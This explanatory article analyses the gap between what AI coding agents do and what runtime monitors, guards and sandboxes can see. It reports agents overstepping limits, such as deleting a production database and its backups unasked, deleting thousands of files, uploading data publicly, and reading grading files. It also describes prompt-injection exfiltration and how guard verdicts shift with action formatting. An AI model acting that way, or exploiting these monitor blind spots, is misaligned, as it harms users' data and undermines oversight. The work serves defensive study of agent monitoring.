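# The semantic gap between what an AI agent does and what its runtime monitor sees

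## What does a runtime monitor see when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop so that it can act as well as write text. A runtime monitor is any component that observes those actions while the agent works, to block, flag or log them. The monitor evaluates a record of the action, which may be a JSON object (a common structured text format), a command string, a summary or a stream of operating-system events. An action's effect is the change it makes in the world, such as an altered file, a delivered message or a payment. Safety policies are mostly about effects. The semantic gap is the difference between the terms in which a monitor observes a system and the terms in which its policy is stated.

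### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function or command with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls before the model writes its final message and the turn ends.

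Two features of the loop matter for monitoring. First, the model only emits text and the harness carries out the actions, so another component can step in between the request and its execution. Second, whatever a tool returns, including text written by a stranger, goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions.

### One action at five levels

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests. The request is the top level. It sets the purpose (run the tests) and the mostly unspoken limits (do nothing that would surprise a reasonable colleague).

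The next level down is the rationale, the text in which the agent explains the action it is about to take. Monitors cannot always read it. In Bolin's example from Codex, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block.

The serialized tool call, which is the request written out as text for the harness, comes next. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, shows the record for exactly this action. It contains the tool (Bash, a Unix command shell), the command (`npm test`), a description ("Run test suite"), a two-minute timeout, the working directory and a few session identifiers.

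`npm` is a package manager for JavaScript, and what `npm test` does depends on the project. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, the command runs up to three scripts, `pretest`, `test` and `posttest`, which each project defines in its `package.json` file. npm passes each script to a shell, which can start any executable program. Suppose this project sets `test` to a standard test runner and `posttest` to a script that uploads a coverage report, a list of which lines of code the tests exercised, to an outside service. The shell starts the test runner, which opens a few hundred source files and writes some temporary ones. Another process then opens a network connection. Each step involves a system call, which is a program's request to the operating system kernel, for example to open a file or start a process.

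The last level is the final state. The developer's disk has a new folder of results, and somebody else's server has a new report.

All of this is harmless and ordinary, but the upload doesn't appear in the request, the rationale or the tool call, and the agent may have had no information about it.

### What reaches each monitor, and when

| Monitor | What reaches it for `npm test` | When it acts |
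|---|---|---|
| Guard | The command string, often the user's request, sometimes the rationale | Before the call runs |
| Application trace | The request, the call, the printed output, and the rationale if it is readable | Logs as the agent works; people mostly read it afterwards |
| Kernel monitor | Processes and file accesses, and network connections if it covers them | During the run |
| Sandbox | Attempts to use files or network routes | During the run, by refusing access |

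A guard is a monitor that approves or blocks a proposed tool call before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model acts as the guard and takes over the approvals that users otherwise click through. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the guard to approve a bad action, and removes tool outputs because they can contain hostile text. This leaves the guard with less context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the guard cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the tool calls. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

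Anthropic instructs this guard to judge a command by its real-world impact, not its wording. The guard can do this for a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script's text was part of a tool call. It is harder to do for a `posttest` line that a colleague added to `package.json` last year. The agent may well have read the file, but the contents came back as tool output, which the guard does not get.

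*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the monitor's job. The monitor keeps a description *s* of the current state, takes the proposed call *t*, computes a predicted next state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), and blocks the call if the policy rejects *s′*. Its decision therefore depends on how well Δ predicts the call's consequences. An engineer can more or less write Δ down for a call that moves a stated sum to a stated account, but for `npm test`, Δ depends on `package.json` and on every program that file names.

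One remedy is to show the monitor more of the state in which the agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the guard now gets the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. The guard also gets information on whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, since the same upload command can be routine or a leak. Anthropic made changes of this kind after Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked the guard with synthetic cases, and the guard's miss rate on those attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added new rules about handling sensitive data at the same time, so the added context may not explain the whole drop.

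An application trace is the log that the harness and its tools write about a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions, tool calls, tool outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and final responses as things such logs can hold. The trace holds more about purpose than any other record in the table. But *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that its smallest unit is a single action, so when an agent runs a helper script, the trace records the command but not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted. The coverage upload would appear only if the script printed a line about it.

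AgentSpy records system calls and network traffic instead. Bühler and colleagues ran it on 77 tasks, three times each, and looked at the tasks where every run passed its tests. In 18% of those cases the agent also did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. The tests check the final state and evidently miss some of what the agent does along the way.

A kernel monitor works at this lower level. On Linux it typically uses eBPF, which runs small, verified observation programs inside the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces which process accessed which file by following six operations (start a copy of a process, load a new program, exit, read, write, rename). This adds 0.2–3.5% to running time. In a controlled scenario, it recovered a chain of events that linked one process to another through a file and was missing from the application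 trace. The paper does not attempt to recover the model's intent.

Whether a kernel monitor can block an operation depends on where it attaches. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) distinguishes security hooks, which run before a sensitive operation completes and can block it, from tracepoints, which run after the event and can only report it. Either way, the tool call is already under way, so a monitor that blocks the upload in `posttest` does so after the tests have run and written their files.

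A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, networks and processes a running tool can reach. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a guard's evidence about a shell command is the command string, while a sandbox's is the mounted files and the network boundary. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation states that the limits in Claude Code apply to every child process, so they would apply to the coverage script as well as to `npm`. By default, a command can write only inside the working directory, and its network traffic goes through a proxy that checks the name of the destination host but not the encrypted contents. If the coverage service is on the approved list, the proxy lets the report through regardless of its contents.

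Coverage across tools also has gaps. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and their child processes, while the built-in file tools rely on permission checks. Codex likewise leaves tools from MCP servers (outside programs that connect to an agent through the Model Context Protocol) to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes. Isolation can also prevent other monitors from seeing what an agent does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate security software could not see inside the virtual machine running Claude Cowork, one of the company's agents.

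None of these monitors observes the far end of a network connection. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led Cowork to upload a user's documents to Anthropic's own service, using an attacker's access key. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was an approved host. Anthropic's servers could not have caught it either, because the request looked like any other customer's.

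### The gap runs in two directions

The term "semantic gap" comes from research on monitoring virtual machines from outside, where the observer saw raw memory but the policy was written in terms of files and processes. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) defines it more broadly. Let Φ(*A*) be what a check establishes about an item *A*, and *R*(*A*) what the recipient needs to be true of it. A gap exists when the check works correctly but Φ(*A*) does not imply *R*(*A*). For the test run, a guard can establish that the JSON is well formed, that Bash is a permitted tool and that `npm test` is on the list of ordinary commands, but these facts do not imply that no data leaves the company.

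Kim and colleagues traced this pattern through 75 security incidents from 2014 to 2025. In 59 of them, the check did not establish what behavior the item would cause. They excluded incidents where the check was missing or broken, so the count describes the forms the gap takes and can't be used to estimate how common it is among attacks in general.

A runtime monitor can miss either the effect of an agent's action or its purpose. A guard that checks declared actions sees the command `npm test` and the user's request to run the tests, but it has to predict what the command will do. A kernel monitor sees the effects without the reason for them. It may record that a process read a configuration file and then connected to an outside host, which fits a coverage upload and the theft of a password equally well. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that tries to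 join the two views, makes the same point with an agent tricked into adding a backdoor to a program. The application log shows that a script ran successfully, and the system log shows a shell writing to a file.

A monitor moved closer to the effect therefore gains information about what the agent did but loses information about what the user asked for, so a gap remains. Enforcing a policy such as "Do not upload customer data unless the user asked for it" requires both kinds of information, as do most useful policies.

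### Two kinds of error

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or flags, and its false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it misses. Lowering one tends to raise the other. Anthropic's monitor has two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and adding the review lowered it to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the review raised the false negative rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate after review could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly a third.

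In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, so missing information about effects does not explain all of these misses. A sufficient record does not guarantee a good decision either. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their approval prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the guard stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but better records would not have helped them much, since the danger was already visible on the screen.

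### Three sources of harm

An honest mistake starts with a wrong belief. An agent might take a shared branch of code for its own or, as in one incident from Anthropic's internal log, read "clean up old branches" as permission to delete them from the server. In a closely related kind of failure, the agent understands the task but oversteps. Bühler and colleagues cite a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public website just to get a link it could cite. The agent's rationale in such cases is sincere, so it may show a monitor what the agent was trying to do, but it will not supply the fact the agent got wrong. The monitor needs that fact, such as who owns the branch or what the user actually authorized.

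In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The resulting tool call departs from the user's request, so a guard that has both can sometimes catch the mismatch without reading the hidden instructions. Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. Anthropic reports that 19% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the model had full access, and about 6% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None succeeded against three Claude models with the guard on, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the Claude results provide little evidence of the guard's effect. The timing of the check matters because, Anthropic warns, once an injected agent has sent data out, the log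 holds only a successful, authorized call.

The remaining source of the gap is a tool that does more than its description covers. The user's request, the agent's rationale and the tool call can all be honest and consistent while the program behind the call does something else as well. A guard that compares the call with the request will find nothing wrong. A kernel monitor may detect the extra behavior if the tool runs locally. In AgentSpy's tests on malicious add-ons for agents, general rules over system calls detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. If the tool runs on someone else's server, a monitor on the agent's machine records only a connection to an approved address, and the server's operator can change what the tool does after the user has approved it.

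## Where is information lost between a tool call and its effect?

In the `npm test` example, the guard's record didn't include the coverage upload because the command gave only the script's name, not its contents. Records leave out decisive facts in at least six other ways, which the table sorts by what fact is missing and where it is when a guard has to decide.

| Kind of loss | Fact missing from the record | Where the fact is when the guard decides |
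|---|---|---|
| Indirect execution | What the named script does | In a file, usually on the same machine |
| Path resolution | Which file the path leads to | In the file system |
| Dependence on state | The present condition of the target | In the target system, where it may change |
| Undeclared side effect | What else the tool does | In the tool's code, perhaps on someone else's server |
| Delayed effect | What happens after the agent exits | Nowhere yet |
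| Accumulation | What the other steps did | In other records |
| Truncation or summary | The part that the logging dropped | In the original call |

A designer's options for addressing each loss depend on the last column. A guard can read a file before it decides, but it can't look up an effect that hasn't happened yet.

### Scripts, paths and current state

When an agent asks to run `./deploy.sh`, the record shows the file's name but not its contents. The script might copy a website to a server, or it might wipe the server first. A guard that could read the file would be able to tell in most cases, but not all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that no guard can determine from a program's text, for every program, whether it will perform a harmful action. This limit does not apply to a monitor that observes every action as the program runs and can stop each one before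 it happens, provided that someone can list the harmful actions in advance.

A path is a name that the operating system resolves to a file or folder, and links can make it resolve to an unexpected place. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case from September 2026. An agent rebuilding a test environment treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, relays the developer's report that the deletion ran through a cleanup script the agent had written. A monitor could have read that whole script without learning which folders were junctions.

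Whether other commands are safe depends on the state of what they act on. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface for an industrial controller. The right answer is to allow the command when the machine's light curtain, a protective beam sensor, is clear, and to refuse it when something interrupts the beam. Software has many such commands. For example, deleting a code branch is routine cleanup if a colleague has already merged the work, but otherwise it destroys that work.

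State can also change between the check and the execution, so a guard that looks it up may still act on an old value. Kim and colleagues found that in 40 of their 75 security incidents, a check did not establish whether a fact still held when the recipient relied on it.

### Tools that do more than they declare

A standard specifies the side effects of a system call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts this with agent tools, which have natural-language descriptions but do not declare their side effects. The Model Context Protocol does not guarantee what a tool does when it runs. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that a malicious tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start other processes.

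In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) took eight open-source tools and made a malicious variant of each that kept the original description and visible function. A record of only the tool's description and the agent's arguments would therefore be the same for both versions. Their rule-based checker reached 88% accuracy on the 16 tools when it also had system-call traces and the effects observed in a mock run.

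### A deletion that reached the backups

Undeclared side effects are often ordinary design decisions that nobody expected an agent to run into. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The database was on servers of the cloud provider Railway. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published the command. Apart from an address and an access token, it consisted of the operation `volumeDelete` and an identifier beginning with `3d2c42fb`. (A volume is a unit of storage attached to a service.)

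The word "delete" was there to read, so a cautious guard could have stopped the call or asked a person. But deleting a volume is routine when it belongs to a test environment, and the facts that made this deletion a disaster were not in the text:

- The identifier gave no sign that the volume held production data.
- The token, which the agent had found on the user's machine, gave access to everything in the account. The rest of the command would have looked the same with a token limited to one project.
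- The deletion extended to the volume's backups. Railway's *Backups* documentation has this in its list of caveats: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Abdelwahab writes that it decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, so a guard that compared the call with the user's request had a fair chance of detecting the mismatch. But to work out how much damage the call would do, the guard needed facts that only Railway's systems held.

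PocketOS had a 30-hour outage. Its founder said the call had deleted all volume-level backups. Abdelwahab says the cascade made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full.

### Effects that depend on earlier or later events

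Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident the company extended this to deletions made by programs (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This makes mistakes recoverable, but it also means that an agent can request a deletion on Monday and exit before the data disappears on Wednesday. A scheduled job or a rule that forwards future email can also take effect after the agent exits. A monitor that stops when the agent does will log the request but miss the effect, and tracing the effect back to the request later requires a record that connects them.

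Harm can also build up over several steps. An agent might read a customer list, compress the folder that contains it, and later upload the archive to a storage service. *AgentTrust* (2026) calls this an exfiltration chain, in which steps that look benign combine to cause harm. The record of each step may be complete, but information is lost because the monitor judges the steps one at a time. *Cordon* (2026) explains that a decision made before execution lacks evidence of what the steps will do, while a decision made after a single operation covers only part of the chain.

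Ravindran and Deochake tested this with 20 scenarios, some built from actions that are plausible individually. For example, network access is appropriate for a weather query but may be unsafe after a tool has read sensitive local files. Their full set of rules classified all 20 correctly, and performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about combinations of steps and about effects that differ from a tool's declaration. Twenty scenarios written by the same team are weak evidence, but the drop is what one would expect if the information needed to classify a scenario is in the relation between steps.

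A repeated call can also have a new effect. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an operator can rewind an agent and try again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes what happens when the agent has acted on the outside world since the checkpoint. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number, and the bank makes the payment. Then the agent crashes, and the framework restores it to the checkpoint before the transfer. This resets the agent's memory but not the bank's ledger, so the agent sends the money again.

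Banks and payment services typically protect against this by discarding any request that repeats an earlier reference number. A conventional program reuses the number when it retries a request, but a language model writes the request afresh and generates a different one. The bank therefore processes a second, valid-looking payment, and Bob ends up with $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of a restore using Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, against a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that included a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. They found a similar problem with single-use approvals. After a restore, the agent has no memory of using an approval and can apply it again to a different target. A simulated service that checked only the approval's signature accepted the reuse in both trials, while a service that kept a list of used approvals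 rejected it.

The second transfer is hard for a guard to catch because the payee and the amount match the user's request. A guard that reads the restored transcript won't find the first payment there. That payment would show up in the bank's ledger, or in a log that the restore did not touch. Zheng and colleagues propose putting such a log between the agent and its tools. It would record every irreversible effect, and a language model would compare each call after a restore with what came before. They have not built it yet, and the model could get the comparison wrong. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

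### Arguments cut short or summarized

Sometimes a tool call contains the information a monitor needs, but the logging drops it. A monitor may receive only the first few thousand characters of a long argument, or a network record may include the destination but not the data sent there. This loss matters most when the operation itself is ordinary. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that some harmful programs do nothing more unusual than write a file, and the harm is in what they write. A record of only the file's name and size omits that harmful content.

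Summaries also require someone to choose in advance what to keep. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested how that choice affects leak detection for an assistant that serves many customers and may leak one customer's data to another. The monitors compared two runs of the same request, made with different data in the other customer's account, to determine whether that data had affected the response. When they compared only the field the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because a language model's wording varies from run to run even without a leak.

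### Why no monitor can separate identical records

All seven kinds of loss can be described the same way. Let *a* be the action and *s* the state, meaning everything else that affects the outcome, such as the script's contents, the tool's code, the bank's ledger and the agent's earlier steps. The record is a function of both, *r* = *f*(*a*, *s*). The output of a monitor that reads only the record is a function of *r*.

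Suppose a harmful case and a harmless one give the same *r*. The monitor receives the same input in both, so it cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong in one of the two cases. If it blocks at random with probability *q*, it is right about the harmful case with probability *q* and about the harmless one with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities sum to one, so on average it still gets one of the two right.

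The same reasoning gives the lowest error that any monitor can reach. For each record the monitor has two options. Allowing it is an error whenever the case is harmful, and blocking it is an error whenever the case is harmless. The best it can do is choose whichever error is less probable, so the minimum total error is

*E*\* = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> min( P(*r*, harmful), P(*r*, harmless) ).

Suppose a guard receives 1,000 identical records, each reading `./deploy.sh`, and 10 of the runs are harmful. Allowing every run produces 10 errors, while blocking every run produces 990. The guard can therefore be at most 99% accurate, and it reaches that accuracy by allowing every run, including the 10 harmful ones.

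Weighting the errors differently changes which policy is best, but it doesn't help the guard tell harmful runs from harmless ones. If a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongly blocked call, blocking everything becomes the better policy. Under any policy, the guard blocks the same share of harmless runs as harmful ones. For example, blocking a random tenth of the calls stops, on average, one harmful run and 99 harmless ones.

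An experiment by Taukoor and colleagues shows how accuracy can hide missing information. They wrote 15 pairs of cases, each with one command and two machine states that call for opposite answers, and added 20 unpaired cases. They tested four open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B denied everything. Their accuracies were 34% and 66% because about two-thirds of the cases called for denial, but neither model answered both cases in any pair correctly. When the researchers added the safety rules and the machine state, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. A simple program that applied the same rules solved all 15. Those rules also defined the right answers, so the program's score shows only that the models now had enough information to solve the pairs.

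Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, found the same limit with agents. They built matched tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket, which determines whether the agent is allowed to take a critical action. Before that fact appears, the two versions are identical, and forecasts of a violation scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent's internal activations can't help at that stage, because the agent hasn't seen the fact either. Once the fact was available and the agent was about to write a tool call, a forecast from those activations scored 0.94.

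*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes two ways to stay safe when the record can't be improved. Designers can make the harmful case impossible in advance, or the monitor can allow only actions that are safe in both of the cases it can't distinguish. Railway's 48-hour delay is close to the second option. A deletion that someone can undo is tolerable whether or not the volume was in production, even though the delay doesn't help a guard recognize a production volume.

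### Why more detail cannot raise the minimum

A new record is finer than an old one if you can work out the old record from the new one. If each record also includes whether `./deploy.sh` will contact an unfamiliar server, the 1,000 records split into 12 where it will, 9 of them harmful, and 988 where it won't, 1 of them harmful. Blocking the 12 and allowing the rest produces 3 wrong blocks and 1 miss, so the minimum number of errors falls from 10 to 4.

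A split can also leave the minimum error unchanged, but it can never raise it, because the guard could ignore the new detail and decide as before, with the same error. If a record with *h* harmful and *b* harmless cases splits into two parts, then min(*h*₁, *b*₁) + min(*h*₂, *b*₂) is at most min(*h*, *b*), because the left side is at most *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *h* and at most *b*₁ + *b*₂ = *b*. Truncation reverses a split, so it can raise the minimum but never lower it.

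The guarantee holds only if the new record keeps everything in the old one. System calls don't keep everything in the command strings, so switching to them could raise or lower the minimum.

The bound is also a guarantee about the best possible monitor. Xu separates the two sources of error with a version of the bound for equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. The best achievable accuracy is then ½ + ½TV, where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when harmful and harmless cases produce the same records equally often and 1 when they never produce the same record. Xu built test cases for which TV is known exactly. When TV was 0, nine language models performed at chance, the best any monitor could do. When TV was 1, a leak meant that the assistant gave, say, a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100% on these cases, so the record contained all the information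 needed, but the models mostly failed to use it and averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%, but made no difference when TV was 0.

More material can make a real judge worse. In *Classifier context rot*, three frontier models from early 2026 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity came first. Ravindran and Deochake's checker blocked more harmless tools when it also had an analysis of their source code. When Taukoor and colleagues added the safety rules without the machine state, correct answers fell from 29 to 18 out of 50 for one model and from 18 to 6 for another. Many of the answers marked wrong gave no verdict, which is a sensible response when the deciding fact is missing.

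A guard's decision can depend on the format of a call, even when the information is the same. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found that some guards block far more harmless actions when they receive the same call as a shell command instead of JSON.

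## Does the way an action is presented change a guard's verdict?

A guard may give different verdicts on two records that hold the same information about an action. Developers usually test guards on tidy JSON calls, but coding agents do most of their work through one or two general tools that run shell commands or Python code, so the guard has to judge a string. In ToolRosetta, Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how changing only the way an action is written affects a guard's verdicts.

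### One action in four forms

The test cases came from TS-Bench, a collection of agent steps that Mou, Xue and colleagues, in *ToolSafe*, built for testing guards. Each step has the user's request, the history so far, the available tools, the action the agent proposes, and a label of safe or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the action and kept the request, the history and the label the same. A hotel booking, for example, would take these forms:

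| Form | What the guard receives as the action |
|---|---|
| JSON | The tool `reserve_hotel` with `{"hotel": "Harbour Inn"}` |
| Python | A Python tool with `reserve_hotel(hotel="Harbour Inn")` |
| Shell | A shell tool with `reserve_hotel --hotel "Harbour Inn"` |
| Prose | "I will now book a room at Harbour Inn." |

A program wrote the Python and shell versions, then parsed each one back to confirm that it contained exactly the original tool and arguments. All 6,764 steps it could convert passed this check, so every rewritten step could keep its label. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, wrote the prose versions, and other models checked most of them by recovering the tool call from the sentence.

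Hosted models do not always give the same answer to the same input, so some verdicts change regardless of how the action is presented. The researchers measured this noise with two placebos. One added a single space after the action, and the other added the Python tool to the tool list but left the action unchanged. They then subtracted the placebo's share of changed verdicts from each form's share.

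The main results cover 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, where the danger is indirect prompt injection, and 718 from AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful. Of the eleven guards, five are small models trained specifically to judge agents, and five are general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. The eleventh is a control that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash again, but without the user's request.

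### Mostly over-blocking

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo actions that each guard blocked when the actions were presented as JSON, and the change in percentage points when the same actions were presented as shell commands.

| Guard | Harmless blocked, JSON | Change as shell | Harmful blocked, JSON | Change as shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | 31% | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 100% | 0.0 |
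| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | 91% | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | 88% | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 99% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | 99% | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 | 90% | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 34% | +1.2 | 97% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 98% | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 | 100% | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialized guards (the first five rows) blocked far more harmless actions. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained, blocked 29% of them, up from 7.8%, and its rate rose 38 points on 4,826 further steps from its own benchmark. The Python form had a smaller effect, raising the rates of the same four guards by 5 to 19 points. Prose had the least effect on the guards that could process it, but four of the specialized guards require a parsed call and rejected it outright.

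The general-purpose models were nearly stable. Gemini changed no verdicts on AgentDojo under either code form, and rewriting the actions changed Gemini's and Claude's error rates by at most 3.4 points on either set of steps. But a stable guard can still be inaccurate, as Qwen was when it blocked about a third of the harmless actions however they were written.

Across the four unstable guards, the shell form caused 1,134 new blocks of harmless AgentDojo actions and only 6 new misses of harmful ones, so the experiment is much stronger evidence of unreliable judgement than of missed attacks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard became less able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, because its average accuracy over the two kinds fell from 0.903 to 0.829. But a guard that had only become more cautious, and so blocked more actions of both kinds, could show the same fall.

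Over-blocking reduces safety if people respond by switching the checks off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts. A guard that blocks 29% of harmless commands would give people a strong reason to switch it off too.

It isn't clear why StepGuard's verdicts held steady. StepGuard and TS-Guard, an older guard from the same group, both learned from JSON calls, so training on JSON can't be the whole explanation. StepGuard's training examples also pair the same context with different actions, which may have taught it to rely less on syntax, but five guards are too few to tell. Three of the five, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, normally judge whole runs or plans, and they did badly on single steps even in JSON. Only StepGuard and TS-Guard were trained to judge single steps, and TS-Guard's verdicts changed with the presentation.

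### Why the parser works only here

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also wrote a forty-line parser that turns the Python or shell string back into the original JSON call before the guard reads it. This necessarily removes the whole shift, because the guard then receives exactly the input it had at the start.

The parser works because each string contains one call to a known tool with its arguments written out. Ordinary shell commands often lack such a call. A command may loop over a list of files that exists only when it runs, pass one program's output to another, or start a script such as `./deploy.sh`. The parser then has no original call to restore, and predicting what arbitrary code will do is much harder. Demirkiran and Ernstberger state that the parser is not a defense for such code, and they executed none of the commands.

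The result still gives designers a reason to convert every call to one standard form before the guard judges it, which is easy if the agent's tools have a fixed set of operations. A guard's score on JSON calls is also a poor predictor of how often it will block a coding agent, so the people who deploy the guard should test it on the strings the agent actually writes.

### Reading the structure and judging the danger

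Syntax may matter so much because some guards have trouble reading the record at all. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 guards on more than 1,000 traces of agents making several tool calls in a row. They started with runs in which an agent had done its task correctly, then used code to insert one fault at a known step and cut the trace off there, so the guard had to judge the action before it ran. The 12 kinds of fault ranged from a leaked access key to a tool description with an argument's type removed.

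The guards did little better than chance when asked only whether a trace was safe or unsafe. Even when given definitions of the 12 faults, the best guard averaged 62.8% over faulty and harmless traces, where guessing gives 50%. Many of the general-purpose models flagged nearly every trace, while most of the specialized guards passed nearly every trace.

Verdicts depended on the format of the question as well as the format of the record. When Qwen3-14B had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it flagged about 90% of the harmless traces. When it had to choose between "benign" and four named groups of faults, it flagged 16% of the harmless traces and still caught 83% of the faulty ones. The same change barely helped Gemini 3 Flash. More categories were not always better, as Qwen3-4B averaged 81% with five options and 55% with thirteen.

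Chen and colleagues compared the scores with the models' results on other tests. The correlation was 0.80 with a test of spotting errors in text written from structured data, 0.63 with a coding test, and 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its rules. They conclude that reading structured data is the main bottleneck. A correlation can't establish that, since some models may be better at both tasks. ToolRosetta supports the conclusion more directly, because it changed only the syntax and most of the specialized guards' results shifted. Neither result shows that a guard that can read structured data will also judge actions correctly. Several of the TraceSafe faults are also closer to software defects than to dangers, so a guard that allows a missing type hint may be following a sensible policy.

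### Should the guard read the agent's rationale?

Another ToolRosetta condition deleted the rationale and left the call unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 3.2 points fewer harmless AgentDojo actions and caught no fewer harmful ones, apparently because the rationale there often echoes the hidden instruction. Llama 4 Maverick, Nemotron and AgentDoG blocked 4, 5 and 12 points more harmless actions, respectively, while StepGuard's rate did not change.

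A control run of Gemini suggests why a rationale helps a guard. On AgentHarm, removing the rationale lowered the share of harmful actions Gemini caught by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4) when it was not shown the user's request, but did not lower it when the request was included. Gemini seems to have inferred the user's intent from the rationale when it could not see the request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran this control on only one model, so the explanation may not apply to the others.

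The main argument for showing a guard the agent's reasoning is that it can reveal harm that the actions alone do not. In an example from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), a monitor judged a covert file transfer harmless when it had only the agent's low-level actions, but recognized it when it also had the agent's reasoning. Monitoring was also worse overall without the reasoning. But the monitor received the task instruction whenever it received the reasoning, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the instruction. In rare cases the reasoning made detection slightly worse, probably because the monitor reasoned its way to a harmless interpretation.

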